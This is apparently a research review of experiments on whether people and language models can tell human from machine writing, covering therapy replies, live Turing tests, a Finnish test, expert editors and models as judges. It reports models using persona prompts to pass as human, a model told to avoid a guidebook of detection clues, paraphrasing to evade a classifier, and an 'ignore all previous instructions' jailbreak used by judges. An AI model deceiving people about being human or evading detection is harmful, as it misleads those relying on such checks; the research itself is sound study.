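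Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, gave the human experts a better chance. They wrote 18 short scenes from couple therapy and asked 13 experts, mostly clinical psychologists, to reply to them. The experts knew they were competing with ChatGPT 4.0. They voted on one another's replies to choose the best for each scene, and the researchers did the same with ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's prompt described good therapy at length and told the model that it was competing with therapists. In March 2024, 830 Americans read either the human or the ChatGPT reply to each scene, chosen at random, and labelled it as a therapist's or ChatGPT's.

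Judges recognised 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's, an accuracy of about 54% and a d′ of about 0.2. Hatch and colleagues emphasise the five-point difference between these figures, which they had predicted would be close to zero. But this difference measures response bias, and it would be zero whether judges recognised every reply or guessed at random. The largest difference on any scene was 30 points, because most people took both replies for a therapist's.

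Accuracy, averaged over the two figures for each scene, ranged from 41% to 69% and was below 50% on five of the 18 scenes. About 830 people judged each scene, so chance explains little of that spread. If the scenes are a sample of the problems couples might bring to therapy, the interval around 54% runs from roughly 50% to 58%.

Clinicians did no better with newspaper advice. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) used six problems that readers had sent to the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter, with the answers its experts had published. A chatbot built on GPT-4, given 20 other columns to draw on and told to copy their style, answered the same six. The judges were 43 licensed clinicians, nearly all psychologists. (The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* gives 45.) Each received two problems with both answers and could go on to the other four. They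 labelled every answer as AI or expert and judged 104 pairs in all.

The clinicians were right 45% of the time, which is not significantly different from 50%. The two labels within a pair aren't independent, so it is safer to count 104 judgements than 208, which gives an interval of about 36% to 55%. The clinicians can't have been much good at telling these answers apart. It is less clear whether they would do better with other columnists, because one person wrote four of the six expert answers and about half of all the columns, which gave the model plenty of that writer's prose to copy.

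### Differences that readers miss

The machine answers were usually longer than the human ones. Wang and colleagues' effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen GPT-4o answer was longer than a randomly chosen therapist's answer about 98% of the time. The figure was about the same for Llama and 83% for Gemini. Someone who labelled the longer answer in each pair as the machine's would have been right about both answers far more often than the judges were, even though the judges saw the two answers one after the other. To use length this way, however, a judge would have to know already that the machine answers tended to be longer.

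In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) had six models write English tweets conveying ten emotions, 1,000 for each emotion and model, and compared them with human texts from public datasets. A smaller Arabic experiment dealt with personality traits instead of emotions. One of his measures was Tone, a score from a word-counting program that runs from about 1 for very negative wording to 99 for very cheerful wording.

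| Emotion | Human texts | Two of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1 | GPT-4o 93, DeepSeek 94 |
| Fear | 1 | GPT-4o 31, Gemini 39 |
| Sadness | 1 | Jais 3, DeepSeek 96 |
| Disgust | 17 | Gemini 1, Mistral 1 |
| Joy | 92 | GPT-4o 97, Mistral 99 |
| Sarcasm | 66 | Gemini 98, DeepSeek 99 |

Alsadhan chose results that were either far from the human score or close to it, so the table doesn't show how a typical model scored. Still, a score of 93 for angry tweets is odd, and the prompt may explain it. Alsadhan told the models not to name the emotion or use direct synonyms, a rule the human writers didn't have. A model might therefore have written something like "Love waiting forty minutes for a bus that never comes" (an invented example). The program counts "love" as a cheerful word, but a reader would recognize the anger. Tweets by models could therefore differ greatly from human tweets in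 Tone without seeming strange to a reader.

A program trained on these texts separated human from machine English almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.97, or 0.92 without punctuation. (F1 combines the share of texts the program catches with the share of its verdicts that are right, and 1 is perfect.) When Alsadhan ran the texts through a paraphrasing tool, the share of machine texts the program caught fell from 95% to 34%, so it was relying largely on wording. The program had learned from tens of thousands of examples. Alsadhan didn't test people, but someone who reads one tweet doesn't know nearly as much about how often each source uses a particular phrase.

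Some differences between human and machine answers are visible only across many answers. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, compared replies to people who had asked for support on Reddit. GPT-4o's replies averaged 179 words and the Redditors' 183, but the standard deviation was 8 words for GPT-4o and 99 for the Redditors, partly because the researchers gave the models a word limit. A length of about 180 words therefore points towards GPT-4o, but only for someone who has seen enough of its replies to know how little their length varies.

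The machine replies also followed a regular order. The researchers divided each reply into "tactics", such as validating the person's feelings, paraphrasing what they had said or giving advice. Models usually paraphrased and validated first, then gave advice and information, then alternated between reassurance and more advice. In the first experiment, one template of this sort fitted 83% to 90% of the replies by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and 40% of the replies by hired writers with a background in psychology. In the second, which used newer models, it fitted 60% to 83% of the machine replies and 6% of the Redditors'.

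With equal numbers of human and machine replies, a judge who knew the template and labelled every reply that fitted it as a machine's would be right about 73% of the time in the first experiment and 82% in the second. But the researchers found the template by searching through hundreds of replies. A single reply reads like a kind stranger summing up the problem and then making suggestions, which is also how many people write when they want to help.

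### Warmth, disclosure and what still gives a model away

Jakesch and colleagues found that judges of online self-descriptions took first-person language and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although neither was significantly associated with who had written the text. Accuracy was 50% to 52% across six experiments with 4,600 participants, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026).

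Warmth is a poor guide to whether a person wrote a reply. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a review in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI replies over human ones for empathy, so a judge who expects people to be kinder than machines will mislabel many replies. Hatch and colleagues' data fit this. ChatGPT's replies were more positive in sentiment than the therapists', and people attributed nearly half of ChatGPT's replies to a therapist.

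Models usually don't volunteer personal experience, but they will invent it if someone gives them a character to play. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller, 2026), partners took turns answering increasingly personal questions. According to PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*, the 322 people in the first experiment believed they were chatting with a person, but half were chatting with a fictional character generated by Google's PaLM 2. When the conversation was emotionally engaging, participants felt closer to the machine than to human partners, but only if they thought it was human. The study measured closeness, so it doesn't show that participants would have failed a detection test.

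Other evidence suggests that emotional writing can be easier to judge. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024), people and GPT-4 wrote either a description of a relationship or advice about one, and judges rated how human each text seemed. Judges rated the human texts higher, by 0.46 standard deviations for descriptions and 1.01 for advice. If the ratings are normally distributed, a random human text would be rated above a random machine text about 63% of the time for descriptions and 76% for advice.

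In the same experiment, that advantage shrank when GPT-4 was told to seem human. The instruction raised the ratings of its advice by 1.21 standard deviations but made no significant difference to the ratings of people's advice. Going by the published averages, the gap between human and machine advice fell from about 1.3 points on a five-point scale to about 0.5. When simply asked for advice, GPT-4 probably gave the polite, even-handed reply that people associate with chatbots, and the extra instruction removed much of that style.

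The remaining clue is mostly whether a reply mentions a specific personal experience. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first experiment, 68% of the Redditors' replies mentioned an experience of the writer's own, compared with 17% of the hired writers' replies and none of the models'. If models never do this, a judge who labelled every reply with a personal story "human" and every other reply "machine" would be right 84% of the time with the Redditors but only 59% with the hired writers. The clue's usefulness depends on who the human writers are, because people paid to be supportive may keep their own lives out of their replies. It also fails against a model with a persona prompt, unless the judge can check the story.

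Bluntness and uneven tone are less well documented. Wang and colleagues found that the models used more hedging words, such as "possibly", than the therapists did. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that Redditors paraphrased and validated less often than the models. An invented human reply might read "Honestly? Leave him. My sister stayed with one like that for six years and she still flinches when a door slams." It gives one piece of advice without softening it and moves from impatience to sadness in three sentences. A model can write like this when asked, but the models in these experiments, given ordinary instructions, seldom did.

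Personal writing such as application essays also seems to vary in how hard it is to judge. According to *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, 17 readers of personal statements for medical school were right 56% of the time, while two readers of statements for a physical therapy course were right 97% and 99% of the time. Two readers are too few to show much about people in general, but scores that high mean that the machine-written physical therapy statements had some very consistent feature that distinguished them from the human-written ones.

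### Detection, preference and labels

Accuracy in these experiments is easy to confuse with which answer people prefer and how a label changes their opinion of it, which the same researchers also measure. The panel's 54% in the couple-therapy experiment measures how accurately it told human answers from machine answers, not whose advice was better.

Wang and colleagues also measured preference. Before authorship came up, both groups generally rated the models' answers higher than the therapists' for clarity, support and respect. Among the public, whether people could tell who wrote the answers did not significantly predict these ratings (p = 0.267). The estimated odds of favouring the machine's answer more strongly were about 20% lower for judges who could tell, but the 95% interval runs from 46% lower to 19% higher, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

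People can also prefer an answer without preferring its source. When asked where they would rather seek help, 76% of the public chose a human therapist and 9% chose a chatbot. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports a similar difference between ratings and choices.

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) randomly assigned authorship labels to test their effect on ratings of 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up. People wrote half of the advice and GPT-4 wrote the other half. Regardless of the real author, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the advice and others that an AI had, and told a third group nothing. On a five-point scale of overall quality, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 with the human label and 3.91 with the AI label, while the human advice averaged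 3.64 and 3.52. GPT-4's advice thus scored about 0.4 points higher than the human advice. The label changed scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points, which was not significant by the researchers' strict threshold.

Festor and colleagues excluded the 288 participants who misremembered their instructions, so that small effect isn't due to people overlooking the label. The exclusions left 268 people who saw the AI label and only 155 who saw none, so the comparison is no longer perfectly random. The researchers had also picked the advice that earlier judges found most human, and an AI label might do more damage to advice that already sounds like a chatbot.

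The gaps are much larger when researchers group ratings by who people thought wrote the answer. On Hatch and colleagues' scale, which runs from 5 to 35, replies averaged 29.5 when people thought a therapist wrote them and 23.8 when they thought ChatGPT did. In Franke Föyen and colleagues' study, clinicians rated answers 4.12 out of 5 for emotional empathy when they thought an expert wrote them and 2.42 when they thought AI did.

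Both groups of researchers interpret these gaps as bias against AI. But, as in Garcia and colleagues' study of moral answers, people may have attributed replies to the machine because they disliked them, and in the couple-therapy experiment they rated each reply before guessing its author. Festor and colleagues found a much smaller label effect, which suggests that people's tendency to attribute disliked replies to the machine explains a good part of the gap, though the advice and the judges were different. This tendency would also explain why clinicians preferred the answer they believed to be the expert's 94% of the time, even though they preferred the machine's answers overall.

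## How human judges decide, and who judges well

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the questions, but live tests also show what people ask when they want to unmask a machine, and whether it works. The claim that language models have passed the Turing test comes from live tests in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Each game was a paired trial in which a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then said which was the person.

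The judges were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played four games as the judge and four as the hidden human, which gave 1,023 games after exclusions. A game lasted at most five minutes, and a typical conversation had eight messages of up to 300 characters each.

Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B two kinds of prompt. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and supplied background such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could recognise an obvious machine.

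| Machine | Deception rate, undergraduates | Deception rate, Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's deception rate. Judges who faced GPT-4.5 with this prompt were right only 27% of the time, so they had noticed a difference between the two parties but misread it. Jones and Bergen think judges compare each party with their own idea of how people write, and that GPT-4.5 fitted that idea better than the real people did. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won because they made mistakes like a human would. The human players had no persona instructions,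 and Jones and Bergen wonder whether they would have done as well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

Across all six machines, the undergraduates were right in 61% of their games and the Prolific judges in 47%. The undergraduates could ask about things they shared with the hidden human, such as campus lunch spots, but they still usually mistook GPT-4.5 with its persona for a fellow student.

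Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 205 new Prolific judges and 396 games of 15 minutes each, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The deception rate was 59% for GPT-5, 56% for LLaMa and 17% for ELIZA. They conclude that time pressure did not cause the original result, which seems right, but the extra time may have helped judges a little. Against both LLaMa and ELIZA, which appeared in both versions, the Prolific judges were about ten percentage points more accurate in the longer games. Each difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could have produced either one.

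Judges may be more accurate when they ask the questions themselves than when they read someone else's conversation. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that people who read transcripts of live tests were less accurate than the judges who had held the conversations, though the gap was not significant in the later experiment with students.

### What judges ask

In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges most often made small talk, asking about the other party's day, job or other personal details in 61% of games. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether the other party was human in 19%, and in 13% they tested whether it knew about its situation, such as the weather or the layout of the screen. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing imagined.

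Judges were most accurate when they said something strange, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Both approaches were rare. Judges were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen point out that models have learned from a lot of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. This fits the results of ECHO, where acquaintances were close to chance on personal questions.

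The judges chose their own questions, however, so these results don't show that typing gibberish makes anyone a better judge. People who think of trying it may already be better at the task. To find out whether it helps, a researcher would have to tell randomly chosen judges to type gibberish.

Differences in the questions they asked also complicate the comparison between the two groups. Undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions, while Prolific judges asked more about emotions and tried more often to get the other party to say something taboo. The undergraduates' advantage was largest in games where judges asked about logic, maths or current events. But they did better with all but one strategy, so their choice of questions explains only part of their advantage.

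When judges explained their verdicts, 27% of the explanations mentioned style, such as a typo, 23% mentioned how the conversation flowed, and some cited only a feeling. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, which reports an earlier live test with only one hidden party, also found that style and social or emotional impressions mattered more than signs of intelligence. Yet the explanations that most often went with a correct verdict were about how directly someone handled questions and what they didn't know. One judge picked the human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know."

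A judge's idea of how machines behave matters as much as their idea of how people behave. Some judges took ELIZA for the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI, but it came across that way because it understood nothing they said.

### Slang in a Finnish test

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish because models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language. In May 2026, 36 people completed their test against ChatGPT 5.2. Each judge sent a question to a person and the model, read both answers together, picked the one they thought was human and gave a reason. Judges did this at least three times before giving a final verdict. There was no time limit, and games took 30 to 100 minutes.

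The researchers asked the model to write its own persona prompt. The prompt described an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 and recommended incomplete sentences, everyday expressions and some inconsistency. The researchers added one instruction, to match the length of the human's answer.

Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right and 16 were wrong. The researchers counted the other three as undecided because the judges chose the lowest confidence rating. Counting those as half right gives 51% accuracy, with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 68%. The Finnish judges were not very good at spotting this model, but the test was too small to rule out moderate ability.

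Judgements on single questions are more informative because there were 178 of them. Segersven and Henttonen sorted them by what the judge relied on. The accuracies below again count undecided judgements as half right.

| Basis of the judgement | Judgements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 57% |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typos | 58 | 33% |
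| Beliefs about what language models can and can't do | 24 | 65% |
| Signs of a body in a particular place | 14 | 50% |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | 44% |

The 33% for language is the clearest result. The 65% for beliefs about models comes from only 24 judgements and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059), although the paper's table marks it as significant. The categories are also hard to separate, since the two researchers initially disagreed on how to categorise 39% of the judgements.

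Colloquial Finnish misled the judges most. They cited it as a sign of a person in 23 judgements, of which two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In one case, the judge asked what advice each party would give their ten-year-old self. One answer was not to stress about other people's opinions, and the other was to start exercising earlier and buy Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as the human's because it had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, but the model had written it. If the judges had ignored language altogether and done as well on those questions as on the others, they would have been right about 57% of the time.

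Sociologists have long used the same kind of game to see whether people can pass as members of a group they don't belong to. Language is usually the best clue in those games, because outsiders get the group's way of speaking wrong, but it doesn't help judges spot a model that can write colloquial Finnish on request. Segersven and Henttonen also cite an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang but couldn't write convincingly about fear or training discipline. Perhaps questions about experience work better when the experience is unusual, since far fewer people have written about hanging from a rock face than about falling in love.

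### Cues that readers use and cues that work

The Finnish judges used a consistent method that tended to lead them to the wrong answer. Jakesch and colleagues measured this effect in detail with online self-descriptions written by people and by GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their readers' accuracy was close to chance, but the readers agreed with one another slightly more than they would have by guessing, so they must have shared some ideas about what machine writing looks like.

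To find those ideas, the researchers measured about 180 features of the texts and recruited another 1,300 people to mark profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then worked out which features were associated with readers judging a text to be machine-written, and which with a machine having written it. The percentages are changes in the odds of each outcome.

| Feature of the text | What readers inferred | What was true |
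|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | Machine (odds up 10.5%) | Machine (odds up 23%) |
| Repetition | Machine (odds up 8%) | Machine (odds up 47%) |
| Grammatical mistakes | Machine (odds up 5%) | Human (odds of a machine down 15%) |
| Long words and rare word pairs | Machine | More often human |
| First-person wording, family | Human | No significant link |
| Longer text, talk of the past, spontaneous wording | Human | No significant link |

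Readers gave too little weight to repetition, which was a strong clue. Overall, they drew the wrong conclusion from grammatical mistakes, although in their explanations some took mistakes as a sign of a bad program and others as a sign of a fallible person. They also relied on mentions of family, which were useless as a clue because the models had trained on real profiles that mention family.

A simple rule did better than the readers. It labelled a profile as machine-written if at least one in three of the people marking it called it nonsensical or repetitive, and it was right 58.8% of the time. Readers who had to say whether a machine wrote the profile were right 51.7% of the time. So people could notice the useful clues, but they also gave weight to misleading ones. Even the useful clues were fairly weak, since the rule still got about two profiles in five wrong despite combining two or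 three people's opinions.

Nonsense and repetition were typical faults of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but a reader who relies on these clues now will probably mistake most machine texts for human ones. In an experiment with GPT-4o's articles, less experienced readers still mistakenly believed that people write more grammatically than machines and that any unusual word is a sign of a machine.

### Judges who are almost always right

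That experiment also found some people who are very good at the task. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. For each one, they had a model write an article of about the same length to match the title and subtitle. Judges saw one article at a time, without its title, and labelled it human or AI.

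Four judges who didn't use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, were right about 52% of the time when deciding whether a person or a model wrote each of 60 articles. They were confident, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale. Five others, who often used the models for editing and writing, were right about 95% of the time on the same articles. These five then judged 240 more, including some by other models and some that a model had rewritten to evade detection. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

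The individual judges were less consistent. The table gives each judge's accuracy on each set of 60 articles. For the last set, the researchers paid the judges to list the clues they looked for, turned the lists into a guidebook, and told the model to avoid every clue in it.

| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to avoid the clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
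| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 83% |
| 2 | 98% | 75% | 88% | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 90% | 100% | 97% | 58% | 48% |
| 4 | 92% | 92% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 97% | 93% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Leaving out the vote, the average accuracy in the table is 91%. If five judges are each right 91% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority will be wrong on about two articles in 300, which is close to the vote's one error. The judges' mistakes were fairly independent because they looked for different things. One noticed names (63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's contained an Emily or a Sarah), and another concentrated on whether the quotations sounded like speech. Voting helps much less when the judges are poor. Five who are each right 55% of the time would reach only 59%.

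The five judges gave vocabulary as a reason in 53% of their explanations, and they knew particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also mentioned sentence structure (36%), such as lists of exactly three items, and originality (24%). They noted that people tend to repeat "says" after a quotation, while models vary it with "notes" and "explains". Vocabulary could also mislead them. It came up in 31% of their explanations when they mistook a human article for a machine's.

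Researchers who work with language models also do well. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) had 19 of them, from final-year undergraduates to postdocs, judge about 8,800 examples in nine languages. Each judged text in their native language. (These are not the Wang and colleagues who compared therapists with chatbots.) Average accuracy was 87.6%, and most of the trials were paired.

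| Kind of text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers on a Chinese question site | 98–100% |
| English peer reviews | 100% |
| Chinese student essays | 97–98% |
| Chinese government reports, one human text among three | 97% |
| News in six languages | 80–100% |
| Arabic summaries | 82% |
| Russian academic summaries, single texts | 80% |
| Wikipedia, Kazakh | 80% |
| Wikipedia, Vietnamese | 51% |
| Arabic tweets, single texts | 50% |

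Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of text, even for people this experienced. The researchers suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because they have trained on so much of it. The tweets were short and in four dialects. The frequent ChatGPT users in HC3 also found encyclopedia entries hard to recognise, but only when they saw one entry at a time.

Most of these scores come from one judge each, so a low score may reflect the judge's ability or the language as much as the kind of text. Still, the gap in Vietnamese was large, with 80% accuracy on news and 51% on Wikipedia, from 600 pairs of each. Stronger models weren't always harder to spot. One Italian judge was right 88% of the time against a small model adapted for Italian, and 100% of the time against GPT-4o.

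The judges said human texts had more specific names, dates and numbers, more local and cultural detail, and more variation in length and style. When the researchers described these differences in the prompt, the differences shrank or disappeared in the models' new texts in over half of the cases.

### Why familiarity helps in some experiments and not others

Jones and Bergen asked their judges how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Neither answer consistently predicted accuracy, in the short games or the long ones. This seems to contradict the results from Russell and colleagues and from Wang, Xing and colleagues, but differences between the experiments could easily explain it.

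The articles averaged 600 to 800 words. In a five-minute game, the other party typically sent about four messages of up to 300 characters each, at most about 220 words in total and usually far fewer. A judge who knows that GPT-4o overuses "testament" needs enough prose for the word to appear, and a model chatting as a bored teenager is unlikely to use it at all.

Short, informal texts aren't always hard to judge, though. In a 2024 experiment by Chein and colleagues, which Wang, Xing and colleagues summarise, 203 people were right 78% of the time on social media comments and 57% of the time on news. GPT-3.5 wrote the machine texts in both cases, and its comments may have been too formal, a fault that a persona prompt corrects. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fooled Jones and Bergen's undergraduates only 28% of the time.

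Telling a model to evade detection can also fool an experienced judge. Judge 3 in the table above missed all 30 articles that o1-pro wrote with the guidebook, mostly because this judge took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. The Finnish judges made the same mistake. But the other four judges in the table still did well, so prompting alone can't explain the difference between the studies.

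The choice of judges probably matters most. Only one of the first five people whom Russell and colleagues tried did well. They then recruited ten more with similar experience of editing machine text, gave them five difficult articles, and kept those who got at least four right. Five passed, and four of those scored at least 90% on the full set of 60, so six of the ten didn't qualify despite their experience. The 95% on the first 60 articles is partly a result of the selection, because the researchers used those scores to choose the judges. The later sets don't have this problem.

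"Frequent use" also means different things in different studies. One of the four unsuccessful judges used language models every day, but for work in finance and operations. A survey question about how often people use chatbots groups that person with an editor who corrects machine prose for a living. If only a few of Jones and Bergen's judges were like such editors, their skill would barely affect the average for frequent users.

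The experiment also couldn't have detected a small benefit from frequent chatbot use, because each person judged only four games. If the Prolific judges in the short games were split evenly between frequent and infrequent chatbot users, the experiment would probably have missed any difference in accuracy smaller than about 12 percentage points.

The results are therefore compatible. People who regularly edit machine text can become very good at recognising a long machine-written article, while ordinary chatbot use seems to teach people much less. Nobody has yet tested judges like Russell and colleagues' editors in live conversation with a model given a persona, which would show how much of their skill carries over to a short chat.

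### Practice, feedback and warnings

Short training has done little in these experiments. In one experiment, Jakesch and colleagues told half of the judges after every profile whether they were right, but they still scored 51.2%, no better than the rest. Each judge saw only 12 profiles, far too few to learn which clues to trust when the best available ones are right about 59% of the time.

In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the preprint of the five-minute tests, the Prolific judges improved as they played more games but the undergraduates did not. Four games are too few to show much about practice, and Jones and Bergen suggest that future tests let judges practise with feedback. Wang, Xing and colleagues showed some judges labelled examples first and report that this raised confidence and accuracy. But the judges with and without examples mostly read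 different texts, and on the one set of Chinese answers that both groups judged, accuracy was already 99.6% without examples.

The editors in Russell and colleagues' experiment had no training or feedback from the researchers. They had learned from their work, where they saw thousands of words of text that they knew was machine-written. That kind of knowledge is tied to particular models. Judge 2 had never used Claude and relied heavily on the words ChatGPT overuses. When the machine articles came from Claude, this judge's accuracy fell from 98% to 75%, and the judge wrongly labelled nine of the 30 human articles as AI. The other judges who hadn't used Claude did well, perhaps because they depended less on vocabulary.

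People can judge much better when they suspect that a machine might be involved. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* describes a study of 21 women in which those who knew that their chat partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, and those who hadn't been told were right 52% of the time. With so few people, the exact figures mean little. But almost every other experiment described here warned its judges, and people who receive a machine's message in ordinary life usually get no warning, so they will often do worse than judges in an experiment.

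### What a review of 30 studies can support

*Is it Cake or is it AI?*, the broadest recent survey of human judges, concludes that people generally can't tell AI content from human content reliably better than chance. Its author, Ramos, searched one database for studies from 2025 and early 2026, found 22,541 records, and screened the 1,200 the database ranked most relevant. The 30 studies he kept cover text, images and voices.

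Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%, but both extremes come from very few people. Twenty English instructors scored 28% when they tried to identify machine translations into Arabic, and two poetry critics scored 100% because both spotted the AI-generated poem.

Seventeen of the 30 studies reported that people couldn't reliably detect AI content, and six reported that they could. These counts depend partly on the size of the studies. A study of six running coaches is among the 17, although the coaches were 67% accurate, while a study of 250 people who looked at faces is among the six, with an accuracy of only 61%.

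Ramos was right not to average the results. The studies differ in the model, the human writers, the judges and the task, so an average would describe no real situation. For the same reason, the review can't show whether one kind of question is easier than another. In the studies it covers, 576 readers judged narrative texts in Hungarian with 66% accuracy, and 151 consumers judged fake restaurant reviews with 53% accuracy, but neither group judged both kinds of text.

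The review shows that low accuracy is common among people whom researchers recruit without first testing their skill, including many professionals. It has little evidence on people with long experience of machine prose, because it includes none of the experiments by Jones and Bergen, Russell and colleagues, or Wang, Xing and colleagues. Its surgeons, lecturers and therapists took part because they knew the subject of the texts, and some of them may never have edited text written by ChatGPT.

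## Language models as judges

Some language models are better judges than most people, as might be expected given that they train on far more text than any editor could read. But models' accuracy ranges from 3.5%, for GPT-4-Turbo when Ng and colleagues asked it to identify the human answer, to more than 90%. Part of that range comes from how researchers word the question.

### How a model becomes a judge

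The simplest method is to paste the texts into a prompt and ask the model for a verdict. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave each model two conversation transcripts labelled A and B, told it that a machine took part in exactly one, and asked for a single letter. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* showed models one transcript at a time and asked for "Human" or "AI", a confidence from 0 to 100 and a short reason.

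A one-word verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write next. A researcher with access to these probabilities can end the prompt just before the answer and compare the probability of "human" with that of "AI". *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) did this with German texts. The score was the log of the probability of "KI" (AI) minus the log of the probability of "Mensch" (human). If a model gives "KI" 60% and "Mensch" 20%, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. The scores rank the texts from most human-like to most machine-like, even if the model would give the same answer for all of them. In 23 of the 36 main test conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

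The wording of the prompt can affect a model's verdict more than the text being judged. OLMo 2, a small open model, labelled 89% of a set of chat messages "KI" (German for "AI") when Laubrock named the two options in one order and none of them when he swapped the options, so he averaged the scores from both orders. He also told models what share of the texts came from machines. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds that a given text is machine-written by 16, because they go from 1:4 to 4:1. Before the training that turns a model into an assistant, models raised their odds by a factor of 1.2 to 4. After it, five of the six models raised theirs by a factor of about 40 or more, though the size of the effect depended on how he phrased the sentence stating the share.

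Some models also lean towards one answer to any yes-or-no question. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) found that a version of Llama 2 tended to answer "no" whatever text it was given. They rephrased the question so that "no" meant AI, measured the model's average leaning over 50 prompts and subtracted it. The AUC rose from between 0.36 and 0.71 to 0.81. AUC is the chance that the judge ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. The researchers also called the task a stylometric analysis, meaning an analysis of writing style, because the phrase "AI detection" could make the model refuse.

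It's less clear whether reasoning or examples help. When Baidya and colleagues had models reason step by step before judging, Llama 2's AUC rose to about 0.88, though they tested it on only 30 texts per dataset. GPT-4o-mini's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.81 on one dataset and from 0.91 to 0.77 on the other. Putting five labelled examples in the prompt made all five of the larger models they tested worse. The models Laubrock tested barely improved with two examples but usually improved with 16, so a handful may be too few to show a model which cues to trust.

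### The Strange Stories experiment

Zhao and colleagues gave people and models the same task, which makes theirs the cleanest comparison of the two. They used eight stories from the Strange Stories test, in which readers explain a character's lie, joke or misunderstanding. They paired correct human answers with correct model answers, making 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5. Four people and four runs of the model judged each pair in every combination of answer order and instruction ("pick the AI" or "pick the human"), which took 3,824 people. GPT-4 judged in November 2024 and GPT-5 in September 2025.

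| Source of the machine answers | Judge | d′, pick the AI | d′, pick the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | People | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5's answers much harder to pick out than GPT-4's, while GPT-5 was a far better judge than GPT-4. The experiment changed both the judge and the writer, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 would do on GPT-4's answers. But it's unlikely that GPT-5 did better because the texts were easier, since people found the same texts harder.

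GPT-4 attached the wrong labels when asked for the human answer, and it also strongly tended to choose the first answer. Its average d′ and response bias imply that it chose the first answer about three-quarters of the time when asked for the AI's answer. They also imply that it was right roughly 62% of the time when asked for the AI's answer and 30% when asked for the human one. People did not tend to choose the first answer, and GPT-5 barely did when asked for the AI's.

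### Encoding, readout and self-report

Zhao and colleagues measured three things separately to find out why judges succeed or fail. Encoding is the information about authorship that the texts contain, and readout is how much of it a judge extracts. Meta-readout is how accurately judges explain their own choices, which the researchers measured by comparing the explanations with the choices.

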